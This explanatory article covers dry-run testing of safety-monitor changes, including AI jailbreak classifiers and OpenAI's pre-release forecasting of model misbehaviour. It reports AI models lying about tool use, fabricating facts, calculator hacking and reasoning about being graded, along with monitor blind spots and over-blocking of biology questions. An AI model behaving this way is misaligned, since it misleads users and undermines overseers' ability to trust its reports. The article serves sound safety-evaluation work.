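# Dry-run testing of parameter changes in adaptive safety monitors: practice and limits

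## What is a dry run of a safety monitor, and how is it done?

A safety monitor is a component that watches another system and flags, blocks or stops what it classifies as dangerous. Examples include smoke detectors, bank fraud filters and the software that screens conversations with AI chatbots. Most monitors have settings that somebody must choose and that often need to change while the monitor is in service. A dry run tests such a change beforehand by using software to compute what the monitor would flag, block or stop under the new setting, without acting on the result.

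Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, uses a monitor against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give information it should withhold, such as instructions for making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design. The first stage is a check that uses little compute and examines the model's internal activity during every exchange (a user's message and the model's reply). It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, for the final judgement.

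A hospital alarm does a similar job but is much simpler. A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying, and its alarm sounds if the reading stays below a limit for longer than a set delay. In February 2016, one medical intensive care unit lowered the limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay from 10 to 15 seconds, according to *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*.

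The limit and the delay are both parameters. A parameter, or setting, is any adjustable value that affects a monitor's verdicts, such as a threshold, a rule, a time window, or a weight that a classifier has learned. A monitor is adaptive if its settings change while it is in use, whether people change them or the monitor updates them by its own rule. The current setting is called the incumbent, and the proposed replacement is called the candidate.

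A monitor can raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless, or it can miss something dangerous. Its flag rate is the share of all inputs it flags, which anyone can measure without knowing which flags were right. This is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two-stage system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it blocked nothing. Anthropic's shorter account of the same system presents 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are probably close, since nearly all traffic is harmless, but counting flags doesn't show how many were false alarms.

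### Why settings have to change

A monitor's settings can become outdated even if no one changes them. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on correcting safety classifiers after deployment, describes how a classifier's verdicts get worse as traffic shifts because people find new uses for an application and attackers adapt. The guarded system also changes. Uber runs a monitor called Persona Guardrail, which checks messages to and from its customer-facing AI agents against written lists of what each agent should and should not handle. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Persona Guardrail* that adding a function to an agent can justify revising its lists, because requests that were out of bounds become legitimate.

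New attacks can require tighter monitor settings, while excess false alarms can require looser ones. Anthropic made both kinds of change for its Fable 5 model within about two months. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the response, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten set of rules and a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

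Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. A wider margin blocks more dangerous requests but frustrates more people. Moving the threshold of an otherwise unchanged classifier always involves this tradeoff. Retraining the classifier can reduce both missed dangerous requests and blocked harmless ones, or increase both, and developers can't know which without testing.

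In hospitals, the pressure comes mostly from alarms that need no response. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable, meaning that the patient needs some intervention. Staff who hear too many non-actionable alarms may respond late or not at all, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that pulse oximeters in one Kenyan neonatal unit produced 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. One remedy is to fit the limits to the patient. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites a study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by about 15% cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43%.

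### Replay, simulation and shadow mode

Dry runs take three forms, which differ in where the inputs come from and in what the test holds fixed.

| Form | Source of the inputs | What follows a candidate's verdict | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Records of past traffic or readings | Nothing; the record runs on as before | The inputs and everything that came after them |
| Simulation | A modelled world | The model reacts, and later inputs change | The modeller's assumptions about how people and machines respond |
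| Shadow mode | Live inputs, as they arrive | Software logs the verdict; only the incumbent acts | The incumbent's control over real events |

Engineers call a test closed loop if the monitor's verdicts affect its later inputs, and open loop if they do not. Simulation can be closed loop, while replay and shadow mode are open loop. This is easy to overlook in shadow mode because the inputs are live, but they come from users responding to the current monitor's verdicts rather than those of the version being tested.

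Product names do not always match these definitions. In GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more autonomy, "staged" mode previews what a workflow would write without writing it, which makes it a kind of shadow mode. GitHub's "shadow evaluation" is closer to simulation, because the workflow does write, but to a disposable target outside production.

### The procedure

The work starts on paper. Before looking at any results, the testers write down what the change should do and which results would make them accept or drop it. The reason is that the people who built the candidate usually judge it too, and they want it to succeed. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, gives an unusually full account of this step. Wu's monitor reads the daily output of an AI agent system and looks for internal errors that the system has turned into fluent, plausible text. To leave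 shadow mode, it had to meet three conditions:

- no systematic false alarm left unrepaired;
- at least one confirmed catch, or failing that a clean period;
- almost no spending on language-model calls on days without flags.

The second condition is weak, since a monitor that never flags anything would meet it. Wu acknowledges that the monitor passed on the clean-period branch and that its value in live use is unproven. Before examining the data from the enforcing period, Wu also decided that if the monitor had flagged nothing, its precision (the share of its flags that are right) would be reported as undefined, not as 100%. The monitor flagged nothing in twelve days of enforcement, so Wu reported its precision as undefined.

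At Uber, a candidate must meet preset thresholds for security, usefulness to legitimate users, reliability and speed. Pal and colleagues also separate the examples that prompted a change from those used to test it, and they keep near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign in the same set. Otherwise a candidate could pass by fitting the cases its designers had just studied.

Replay usually comes next, because it takes little effort and can be repeated as often as needed. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used 94,575 hours of stored readings from 3,430 hospital patients to predict the number of low-oxygen alarms for each combination of limit and delay, without having to try the settings on patients. A limit of 85% with a 30-second delay gave 3.7 alarms per patient per day, and raising the limit to 89% gave 22.8. Lengthening the delay from 20 to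 40 seconds at the 85% limit cut the alarms from 4.8 to 2.7 a day.

A replay can show only what the recorded data allow. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated that lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% might remove 30% of low-oxygen alarms, but warned that such figures are hypothetical maximums. The data did not show which readings would have kept falling and triggered an alarm at 88% too. Testers can work this out, at least for the events as they unfolded, if they store the full run of readings rather than only a list of past alarms.

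For monitors of text, ordinary records contain too few attacks to test much, so Pal and colleagues replay three collections: clear-cut cases that any version must get right, attacks and hard borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. A candidate version has to pass on all three. Cunningham and colleagues used recorded conversations more narrowly, to choose a threshold. For several of their classifiers, they set it so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This fixed in advance how often ordinary conversations would be flagged, but didn't measure how many attacks would be caught. The team tested that separately by hiring people to attack the system.

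Some changes need to be tested in simulation because the monitor's verdicts affect what happens next. If the monitor blocks a user's request, the user may rephrase it, and the recorded data won't include the rephrased message. When a nurse responds to an alarm by giving oxygen, the patient's next reading rises. With a lower alarm limit, the alarm might not have sounded and the reading might have kept falling. To simulate these effects, testers need a model of the user or patient, and the results can be no better than that model. Teams often skip simulation. At Uber, for example, candidates go directly from offline tests and review to shadow mode.

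In shadow mode, the candidate runs on current traffic in the production system. Wu's monitor had raised no false alarms on its offline test set, but that set held only four harmless documents. On its first production run, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat, an error that would have come back every day. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor flagged nothing in its next 26 days in shadow mode. Two practices make a shadow run more trustworthy. One is to freeze the candidate, as Uber does by putting into service the same saved copy of the settings that it tested in shadow mode. The other, which GitHub advises, is to store each prediction at the moment of decision rather than reconstruct it from logs afterwards.

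Reviewers then read the cases where the incumbent and the candidate disagree. Pal and colleagues insist that a disagreement is not necessarily the candidate's error, because the incumbent may be wrong. For unlabelled traffic, they first ask a stronger AI model whether the agent should have allowed the interaction, without showing it the monitor's verdict. Independent reviewers then judge the cases where that model and the monitor differ, and a sample of those where they agree.

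The decision should now be quick, since it only requires comparing the results with the written criteria. At Uber, a human reviewer independent of the proposal must approve every activation.

Last, the team keeps a way to roll back, that is, to return to the incumbent setting if a problem appears. Uber's engineers edit a copy of a policy, never the one in force, so the old version is ready to restore. Wu needed to change only one variable. But a switch can be faulty too. While preparing to turn enforcement on, Wu found that the monitor's launcher never loaded the file containing that variable, so the monitor would have stayed in shadow mode without anyone noticing. A second fault appeared on the first day of enforcement, when the reports were labeled as if the monitor's verdicts now affected quality scores, but the scores were the same as they would have been in shadow mode. Testing the switch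 in both directions before relying on it takes little effort.

### Reading the disagreements

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges in a day, with a candidate running in shadow mode beside the incumbent. The log gives four counts.

| | Candidate flags | Candidate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent flags** | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| **Incumbent passes** | 120 | 999,380 | 999,500 |
| **Total** | 600 | 999,400 | 1,000,000 |

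The totals give flag rates of 0.05% for the incumbent and 0.06% for the candidate, a net increase of 100 flags a day. The change adds 120 flags and removes 20, so it alters the verdict on 140 exchanges. If it had added 120 flags and removed 120, the flag rates would have been identical even though the verdict changed on 240 exchanges.

The other 999,860 exchanges get the same verdict under either setting. There are surely mistakes among them, but the change neither adds to those mistakes nor corrects any. Everything that distinguishes the two settings on that day's traffic is in the 140. Let *d* be the number of truly dangerous exchanges among the 120 that only the candidate flags, and *e* the number among the 20 that only the incumbent flags. Then

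change in misses = *e* − *d*

change in false alarms = (120 − *d*) − (20 − *e*) = 100 − *d* + *e*

Two people can read 140 exchanges in a day or so, and that reading supplies both unknowns.

Suppose the readers find 30 dangerous exchanges among the 120 and 5 among the 20. The candidate then has 25 fewer misses a day than the incumbent and 75 more false alarms. It passes if the written criteria required only a net gain in dangerous exchanges caught, with no more than 100 extra false alarms. If they also required that the candidate release nothing dangerous that the incumbent stops, it fails because of those five exchanges. Both rules are defensible, and a team that waits for the numbers before choosing between them will be tempted to pick the one its candidate satisfies. It also helps to hide from the readers which setting flagged which exchange.

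The 140 cases cannot show how good either setting is in absolute terms, because any dangerous exchange that both settings pass is among the 999,380 exchanges on which they agree. Pal and colleagues therefore review some of those exchanges too, but finding rare dangers this way takes a very large sample.

### Tools that support it

Commercial software now has shadow mode built in. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore, a service whose gateway checks each tool request from an AI agent against a set of policies. A policy might forbid any request whose text a classifier scores above 0.7 for violent content. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two switches. The first puts a single policy into log-only mode, so the engine evaluates it on every request and records the outcome while still enforcing the active policies. The second puts the whole engine into log-only mode, so the gateway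 blocks nothing, even requests that an active policy would forbid. The engine-wide switch suits a new installation, but using it to test one change in a system already in use would remove all the existing protection during the test.

AWS's main signal for promoting a policy is the number of "decision flips", requests on which the logged policy would have changed the outcome. For a new prohibition, that number is the 120 in the table above and does not include the 20. The engine compares each logged policy with the active ones still in place, and any one active prohibition is enough to deny a request. A candidate with a looser threshold, meant to replace the active policy, would therefore show no flips, even though the swap would let through requests that the active policy now denies. To find those requests, a tester has to look for ones that the active policy denied and the logged one did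 not match. The engine also doesn't compare logged policies with each other, so testing two at once gives no evidence about how they would behave together.

The same records help with choosing a threshold. AWS suggests starting at a plausible value, gathering scores over days or weeks of real traffic, and then using labelled examples to compute precision and recall (the share of dangerous requests that the policy catches) at each possible threshold. Without labels, AWS advises reading samples from the high, middle and low ranges of the scores. This workflow depends on having a score for every request, but AWS's list of metrics defines the logged score as that of a matched policy, so this should be checked first. If only matches produce scores, a trial with a threshold of 0.7 will log no scores below 0.7.

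The payments company PayPal built its own gateway, through which more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses reach language models from several vendors. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) call their practice "shadow first". The gateway always tracks usage, and enforcement is switched on separately. For pilot programmes, enforcement can be set to off, shadow (evaluate and log only) or authoritative. An administrator can also test a draft budget rule on the spending already recorded in the current period, which is a small replay. They are cautious because a new budget applies to the whole period to date, so a rule enabled without testing can block people immediately. When the team replaced the engine that evaluates its rules, it ran the old and new engines side by side and checked that their decisions were identical. Reviewing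 the results is simple when a replacement should change nothing, because every disagreement is a defect.

These rules mostly concern who may use which model and how much they may spend. Deciding whether an exchange is dangerous takes judgement, unlike checking whether someone has exceeded a budget, which takes only arithmetic. PayPal's experience is therefore good evidence that the switches and records work at scale, but not of how well a dry run assesses a classifier.

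### Staged rollout

A candidate that passes its dry run often goes through a staged rollout before it takes over completely. The team enforces the change for a small share of users or sites and widens it only if measurements stay acceptable. Uber does this after shadow mode. If performance worsens, it stops the rollout and keeps or restores the earlier settings. The candidate acts on real people only in a rollout, though engineers sometimes describe shadow runs and small rollouts as neighbouring points on one scale. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) makes this distinction for clinical software. A shadow deployment, whose outputs nobody acts on at first, lets a hospital assess accuracy and safety without risk to patients. A limited rollout of features that directly influence what users do needs careful monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance.

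In the worked example, enforcing the candidate for a typical 1% of traffic would affect 10,000 exchanges a day. The candidate would block about one exchange a day that the incumbent would have allowed, and about every five days it would allow one that the incumbent would have blocked. With the reviewers' figures, a dangerous exchange would get through this way roughly once in 20 days. These numbers are small, but rolling back the setting cannot recall an answer that a user has already read. In return, the team sees for the first time how users respond to the candidate's verdicts, including whether those it blocks give up, complain or rephrase.

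## What have dry runs found, and how well have they forecast live behaviour?

A dry run produces a forecast, such as how often a monitor will flag something once a candidate setting takes effect. Checking the forecast requires measuring the same quantity after the change, and few published accounts give both numbers. Some give only the dry run's result, which can still reveal faults that earlier tests missed. The most detailed comparison of forecasts with outcomes comes from OpenAI and concerns new AI models rather than new monitor settings.

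### Flag rates on public chats and live traffic

In a shadow run from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic's two-stage jailbreak monitor flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first stage passed about 5.5% of this traffic to the second, so about one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a flag.

The 5.5% escalation rate matters mainly because it affects how much computing the system needs. The first stage adds almost none because it reuses calculations the model makes anyway, while the second stage is a separate language model that has to process the exchange. The complete system needed about a fortieth of the extra computing that an earlier design needed to run one large classifier on everything. A shadow run measures escalation well because nobody has to judge which exchanges were dangerous.

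The 0.05% refusal rate is harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% of production traffic that Anthropic's first published version of the monitor refused. But their own version of that older design, built for comparison, refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall from 0.38% can't be due to the new two-stage design.

Their figures also allow a rough check on replay. The table lists the team's target flag rates on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, alongside the flag rates on production traffic.

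| Design | Target on WildChat | Production rate |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |
| Final system, whose first stage reads the model's internal activity | None stated | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues attribute only the last production rate to shadow mode. Even that is unclear, because they write in an appendix that the production rates come from the first week after deployment, which does not fit a month-long shadow run.

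The three designs with a stated target flagged less in production than on WildChat, by factors of 1.4, 2.6 and 2.8. Part of the largest gap arises because the team set that target for the second stage alone, and adding a stage before it can only reduce the number of exchanges it flags. The first two designs had the same target, yet one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. Different traffic may explain some of this, since they guarded different Claude models. Replaying public chats roughly predicted the flag rate, but it would not have shown which design would refuse less in production.

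The final system flagged more traffic than two of its predecessors. Its advantages were low cost and better resistance to hired attackers, but of these the shadow run could measure only cost.

### Faults that appeared after the offline tests

Wu's monitor of an AI system's daily output shows how a shadow run can reveal faults that offline tests miss. After the monitor raised a false alarm over star ratings on its first production run, Wu changed the rule to count repeated descriptive sentences but not repeated ratings, then reran the offline tests. As before, the monitor caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms. The offline tests could not distinguish the faulty rule from the repaired one because none of their harmless documents contained the pattern that had caused the false alarm.

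That first run took place the day before the official shadow period began, so the official result of 26 days without a flag leaves out the day when shadow mode was most useful. Anyone reading only that result would conclude that shadow mode had found nothing.

The quiet shadow period accurately forecast the workload. After the 12 quiet days of enforcement, Wu counted another 56 daily records without a flag by 5 October 2026. But on 18 August, a person reading one of the system's nightly reports noticed two faulty source-credibility labels. The AI system had invented one kind of label and had given a social media source too high a rating. None of the monitor's rules could detect either error, so the absence of flags did not show that the labels were correct. Wu added a new rule that day.

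Wu also found that some tests were not properly dry. Preview runs of the monitor saved their scores and status to the production record. Automated tests on the production machine also added invented failures to the monitor's score history about three times a day for roughly two months. Wu discovered these failures while collecting the shadow data to decide whether to start enforcement, a decision that would otherwise have rested partly on them.

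Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tried to measure how much a shadow stage adds in general by planting faults. They tested updates to a simulated robot arm's skills, such as grasping or placing an object, rather than changes to a monitor. Each run included 18 harmless updates and 24 faulty ones. They first ran updates in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, using standard tasks and adding disturbances such as noise and delays. Updates then ran in shadow mode beside the version in use.

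The sandbox accounted for 60% of the detected regressions, meaning ways in which an update was worse than the version it would replace. The other 40% appeared only in shadow mode. The split varied greatly by type of fault:

- The sandbox found all the cases in which an update made it harder to recover from a failure, about six per run.
- It found 24 cases of actions drifting towards or past the limits of the robot's safety policy, and shadow mode found 17 more.
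- It found none of the eight cases of unstable retrying, in which an update repeats actions too often. These appeared only with the timing of the shadow stage.

The 60:40 split depends on which faults Qin and colleagues planted. With more recovery faults and fewer timing faults, the shadow stage would have contributed less. The "live" inputs were also simulated, and the shadow stage took about four milliseconds per update in the faster of the two test environments, so the experiment is better evidence about which faults a sandbox misses than about how many a real shadow run would catch.

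A team that measures only task success can miss the benefit of a shadow stage. Qin and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the shadow stage, mostly by recalculating from the recorded runs. The share of activated updates that led to unsafe behaviour rose from zero to 6.2%, while the robot's task success rate fell only from 67.7% to 67.2%.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

These studies do not show how close a typical forecast comes to the live result. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI address that question for language models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using a method they call Deployment Simulation. They forecast how often a new model will misbehave, whereas a monitor dry run forecasts how often a monitor will flag something under a new setting. The reasoning is similar in that testers run recorded inputs through a candidate,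 count the outcomes of interest and assume that the rate will hold after release.

The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply, in an environment built to resemble the live product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
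4. **Forecast.** The team adds any important discoveries to its list and fixes the instructions that an AI grader will use for each kind. The share of replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Despite its name, this is mostly replay as defined earlier, because only one reply is new and no simulated user answers it. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

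Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the graders' mistakes. If the graders miss half the cases in both sets of conversations, the forecast can match the live measurement perfectly even though both are half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning four releases in the GPT-5 series. They removed identifying information and included only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, coding tools and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to much of ChatGPT's traffic but not all of it. Of the 20 categories of behaviour, 11 were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the others were forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing facts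 or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

The team blinded its forecasts for GPT-5.4 by fixing them before looking at the outcomes. It registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the test environment and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team examined the results.

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two errors in the figures for the methods they had compared with Deployment Simulation. One was a copying mistake that had put the previous rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both corrections made Deployment Simulation look relatively worse, and the paper reports the results at each stage. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective, so they are weaker evidence.

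### How close the forecasts came

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, Deployment Simulation, with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Across three releases, they found 13 cases where the live rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment Simulation got the direction right for 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%).

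Three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts concern extremism. That test produced no extremist content from any of the models, so it predicted no change, which counts as wrong. These failures are real, since a test that always returns zero is no help. But without extremism, Deployment Simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10, a much smaller gap than in the headline figures. Only four of the 13 changes involve GPT-5.4, the release with blinded forecasts. Deployment Simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

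For the 14 smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Neither did much better than a coin toss.

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's shorter account, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the live rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Forecasts and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but forecasts can achieve a high correlation by capturing the large differences between types of failure, even if they are little help in predicting what will change. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe self-harm assistance in fewer than 4.

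A more demanding comparison is with the assumption that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues used each behaviour's live rate under GPT-5.2 as a rival forecast for GPT-5.4. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
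| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To score a forecast, the team used a measure of how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. If *p* is the forecast share of replies and *r* the observed share, then

loss = −[*r* ln *p* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*)]

A lower loss is better. The loss is high when the forecast is close to zero but the behaviour turns out to be fairly common.

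Deployment Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than that of the no-change forecast. If neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to Deployment Simulation would occur about two times in three (*p* = 0.66). The study therefore found no overall gain over assuming that the rates would stay the same.

Three behaviours largely determined the average. The method correctly forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, but its gain there was almost exactly offset by its loss on fabricated facts, where it forecast a fall and the rate rose. Most of the remaining difference between the two methods came from calculator hacking, and they would have almost tied without that category.

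Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Their method came closer than a forecast of no change on 8 of these, and on 3 of the 9 behaviours that changed less. This is encouraging because large changes matter most to a release decision, but nobody can identify those 11 behaviours before release. Selecting them also favours the method, since a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for each of them.

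A test can reveal a behaviour but poorly estimate how common it will be. The method's best success and worst failure both involve calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues applied their audit retrospectively, they found it in simulated conversations, so OpenAI could have learned of it before that release. For GPT-5.4, however, the method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The method had predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled.

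### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the live system, or because people send different inputs after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 in the test environment twice, once on conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and once on conversations from its own period. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

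forecast ÷ live rate = (test rate on old inputs ÷ test rate on new inputs) × (test rate on new inputs ÷ live rate)

The first ratio holds the model and environment fixed, so it measures the effect of changed inputs. In the second, the inputs come from the same period but the environment differs. The two effects can offset each other, for example if one doubles the forecast and the other halves it.

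The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed inputs therefore account for a factor of at most about 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the environment for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated test replies differently from the live product, and they have since corrected it. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but the GPT-5.4 results can't confirm this.

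OpenAI could make this split only after releasing the model, because it needed live data from GPT-5.4. A team changing a monitor can do part of it earlier by replaying the existing setting on recorded inputs and comparing the verdicts with those in the log. The inputs and the setting are the same, so any difference points to a fault in the replay or the records, which the team can fix before testing the candidate setting. Shadow mode also reduces both sources of error, since the candidate runs inside the production system on current inputs.

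Inputs change even when no new version is released. Williams and colleagues found that the typical week-to-week variation in a behaviour's rate under one model was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. The reverse was true only for the largest changes. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, so users did not cause all of the variation. Still, a difference between last month's rate and this month's isn't good evidence that a new version caused it. A shadow run avoids this problem by running both versions on the same inputs.

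The team had sampled conversations from long periods to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have been better. For its next model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations. It warned that the results reflected a particular moment, because both the traffic and OpenAI's processing change over time.

### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder when a model acts as well as writes. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times during one task, and the recorded results of those actions may not fit what a new model does. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems would solve that problem, but could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

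Williams and colleagues used another language model to invent plausible results for each action. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. The simulating model had access to the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past actions and results, and read-only versions of some network services.

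To judge realism, the team showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real records.

The second check is more informative about forecasting, because a simulated result can look realistic and still be wrong, for instance by reporting that a command succeeded when it would have failed. But neither check covers the most difficult case, in which the new model takes a very different path from the old one. The original record is a good guide when the two models behave similarly, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it helps less when they diverge this much, so the behaviour that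 most needs forecasting may also be the hardest to simulate.

OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its report on GPT-5.6 includes forecasts for both ChatGPT traffic and internal traffic. In a simulation OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the later GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol. The test environment can be less accurate for comparing two models than for forecasting a live rate, because a flaw that inflates both counts by the same proportion does not change their ratio. A flaw that affects one model more than the other would still distort the result.

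### Whether models recognised the test

A language model may behave better if it can tell that it is being tested, so Williams and colleagues examined how recognisable their replayed conversations were as tests. They compared the replayed conversations with real GPT-5.2 conversations and a range of purpose-built tests. The purpose-built tests covered capability, such as mathematics and programming, and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

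They used three measures. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classified it as real use or a test. One monitor checked the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test. Another checked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading the model.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Purpose-built tests |
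|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Reasoning about checking or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The classifier identified nearly every purpose-built test, often from obvious features such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, both of which resemble tests.

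A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it while answering. The classifier identified almost all the mathematics and programming tests when asked, but the model's reasoning in those tests never mentioned an alignment test. In the alignment tests, the reasoning often did, and the monitors more often judged that this had affected the model's decisions. Replay therefore has its clearest advantage where developers want to know how a model behaves when it does not think anyone is checking.

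This advantage matters less for most monitors. An oxygen alarm can't detect that it is being tested, and changing a classifier's threshold doesn't make it behave differently in a test than in live use. But if the guarded system is a language model, artificial test conversations may change what the model writes, and therefore what the monitor evaluates. Recorded or live conversations largely avoid this distortion.

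### Public conversations as a substitute

Most outside researchers can't obtain private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much older models. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with the live rates.

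Predictions from the public WildChat data were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for those from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the public data correctly predicted which would misbehave less, against 50% for guessing. Individual errors could be much larger. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the live rate.

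Anthropic's experience with the same public collection was similar, with production flag rates up to 2.8 times lower than the target. A monitor's flag rate is different from a model's rate of misbehaviour, but for both, public conversations can help a team choose a reasonable starting threshold and are a poor basis for choosing between two candidates whose results differ by less than a factor of two or three.

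## How much traffic does a dry run need before a clean result means something?

A dry run on ordinary traffic can measure a change in false alarms within hours, because harmless inputs are plentiful and every false alarm leaves a flag that a reviewer can check. Misses may take months or years to measure, since dangerous inputs are usually rare and someone has to find each miss without a flag.

### How soon a difference shows

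In the worked example, the incumbent flagged 500 of a day's million exchanges and the candidate 600. They disagreed on 140: 120 that only the candidate flagged and 20 that only the incumbent did. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two yes-or-no verdicts on the same cases, uses only these disagreements. If neither setting tended to flag more than the other, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the test statistic as the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

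*z* = (120 − 20) / √(120 + 20) ≈ 8.5

Chance alone produces a value above about 2 or below about -2 less than 5% of the time. A value of 8.5 is like getting 120 heads in 140 tosses of a fair coin, so one day is more than enough to show that the candidate flags more.

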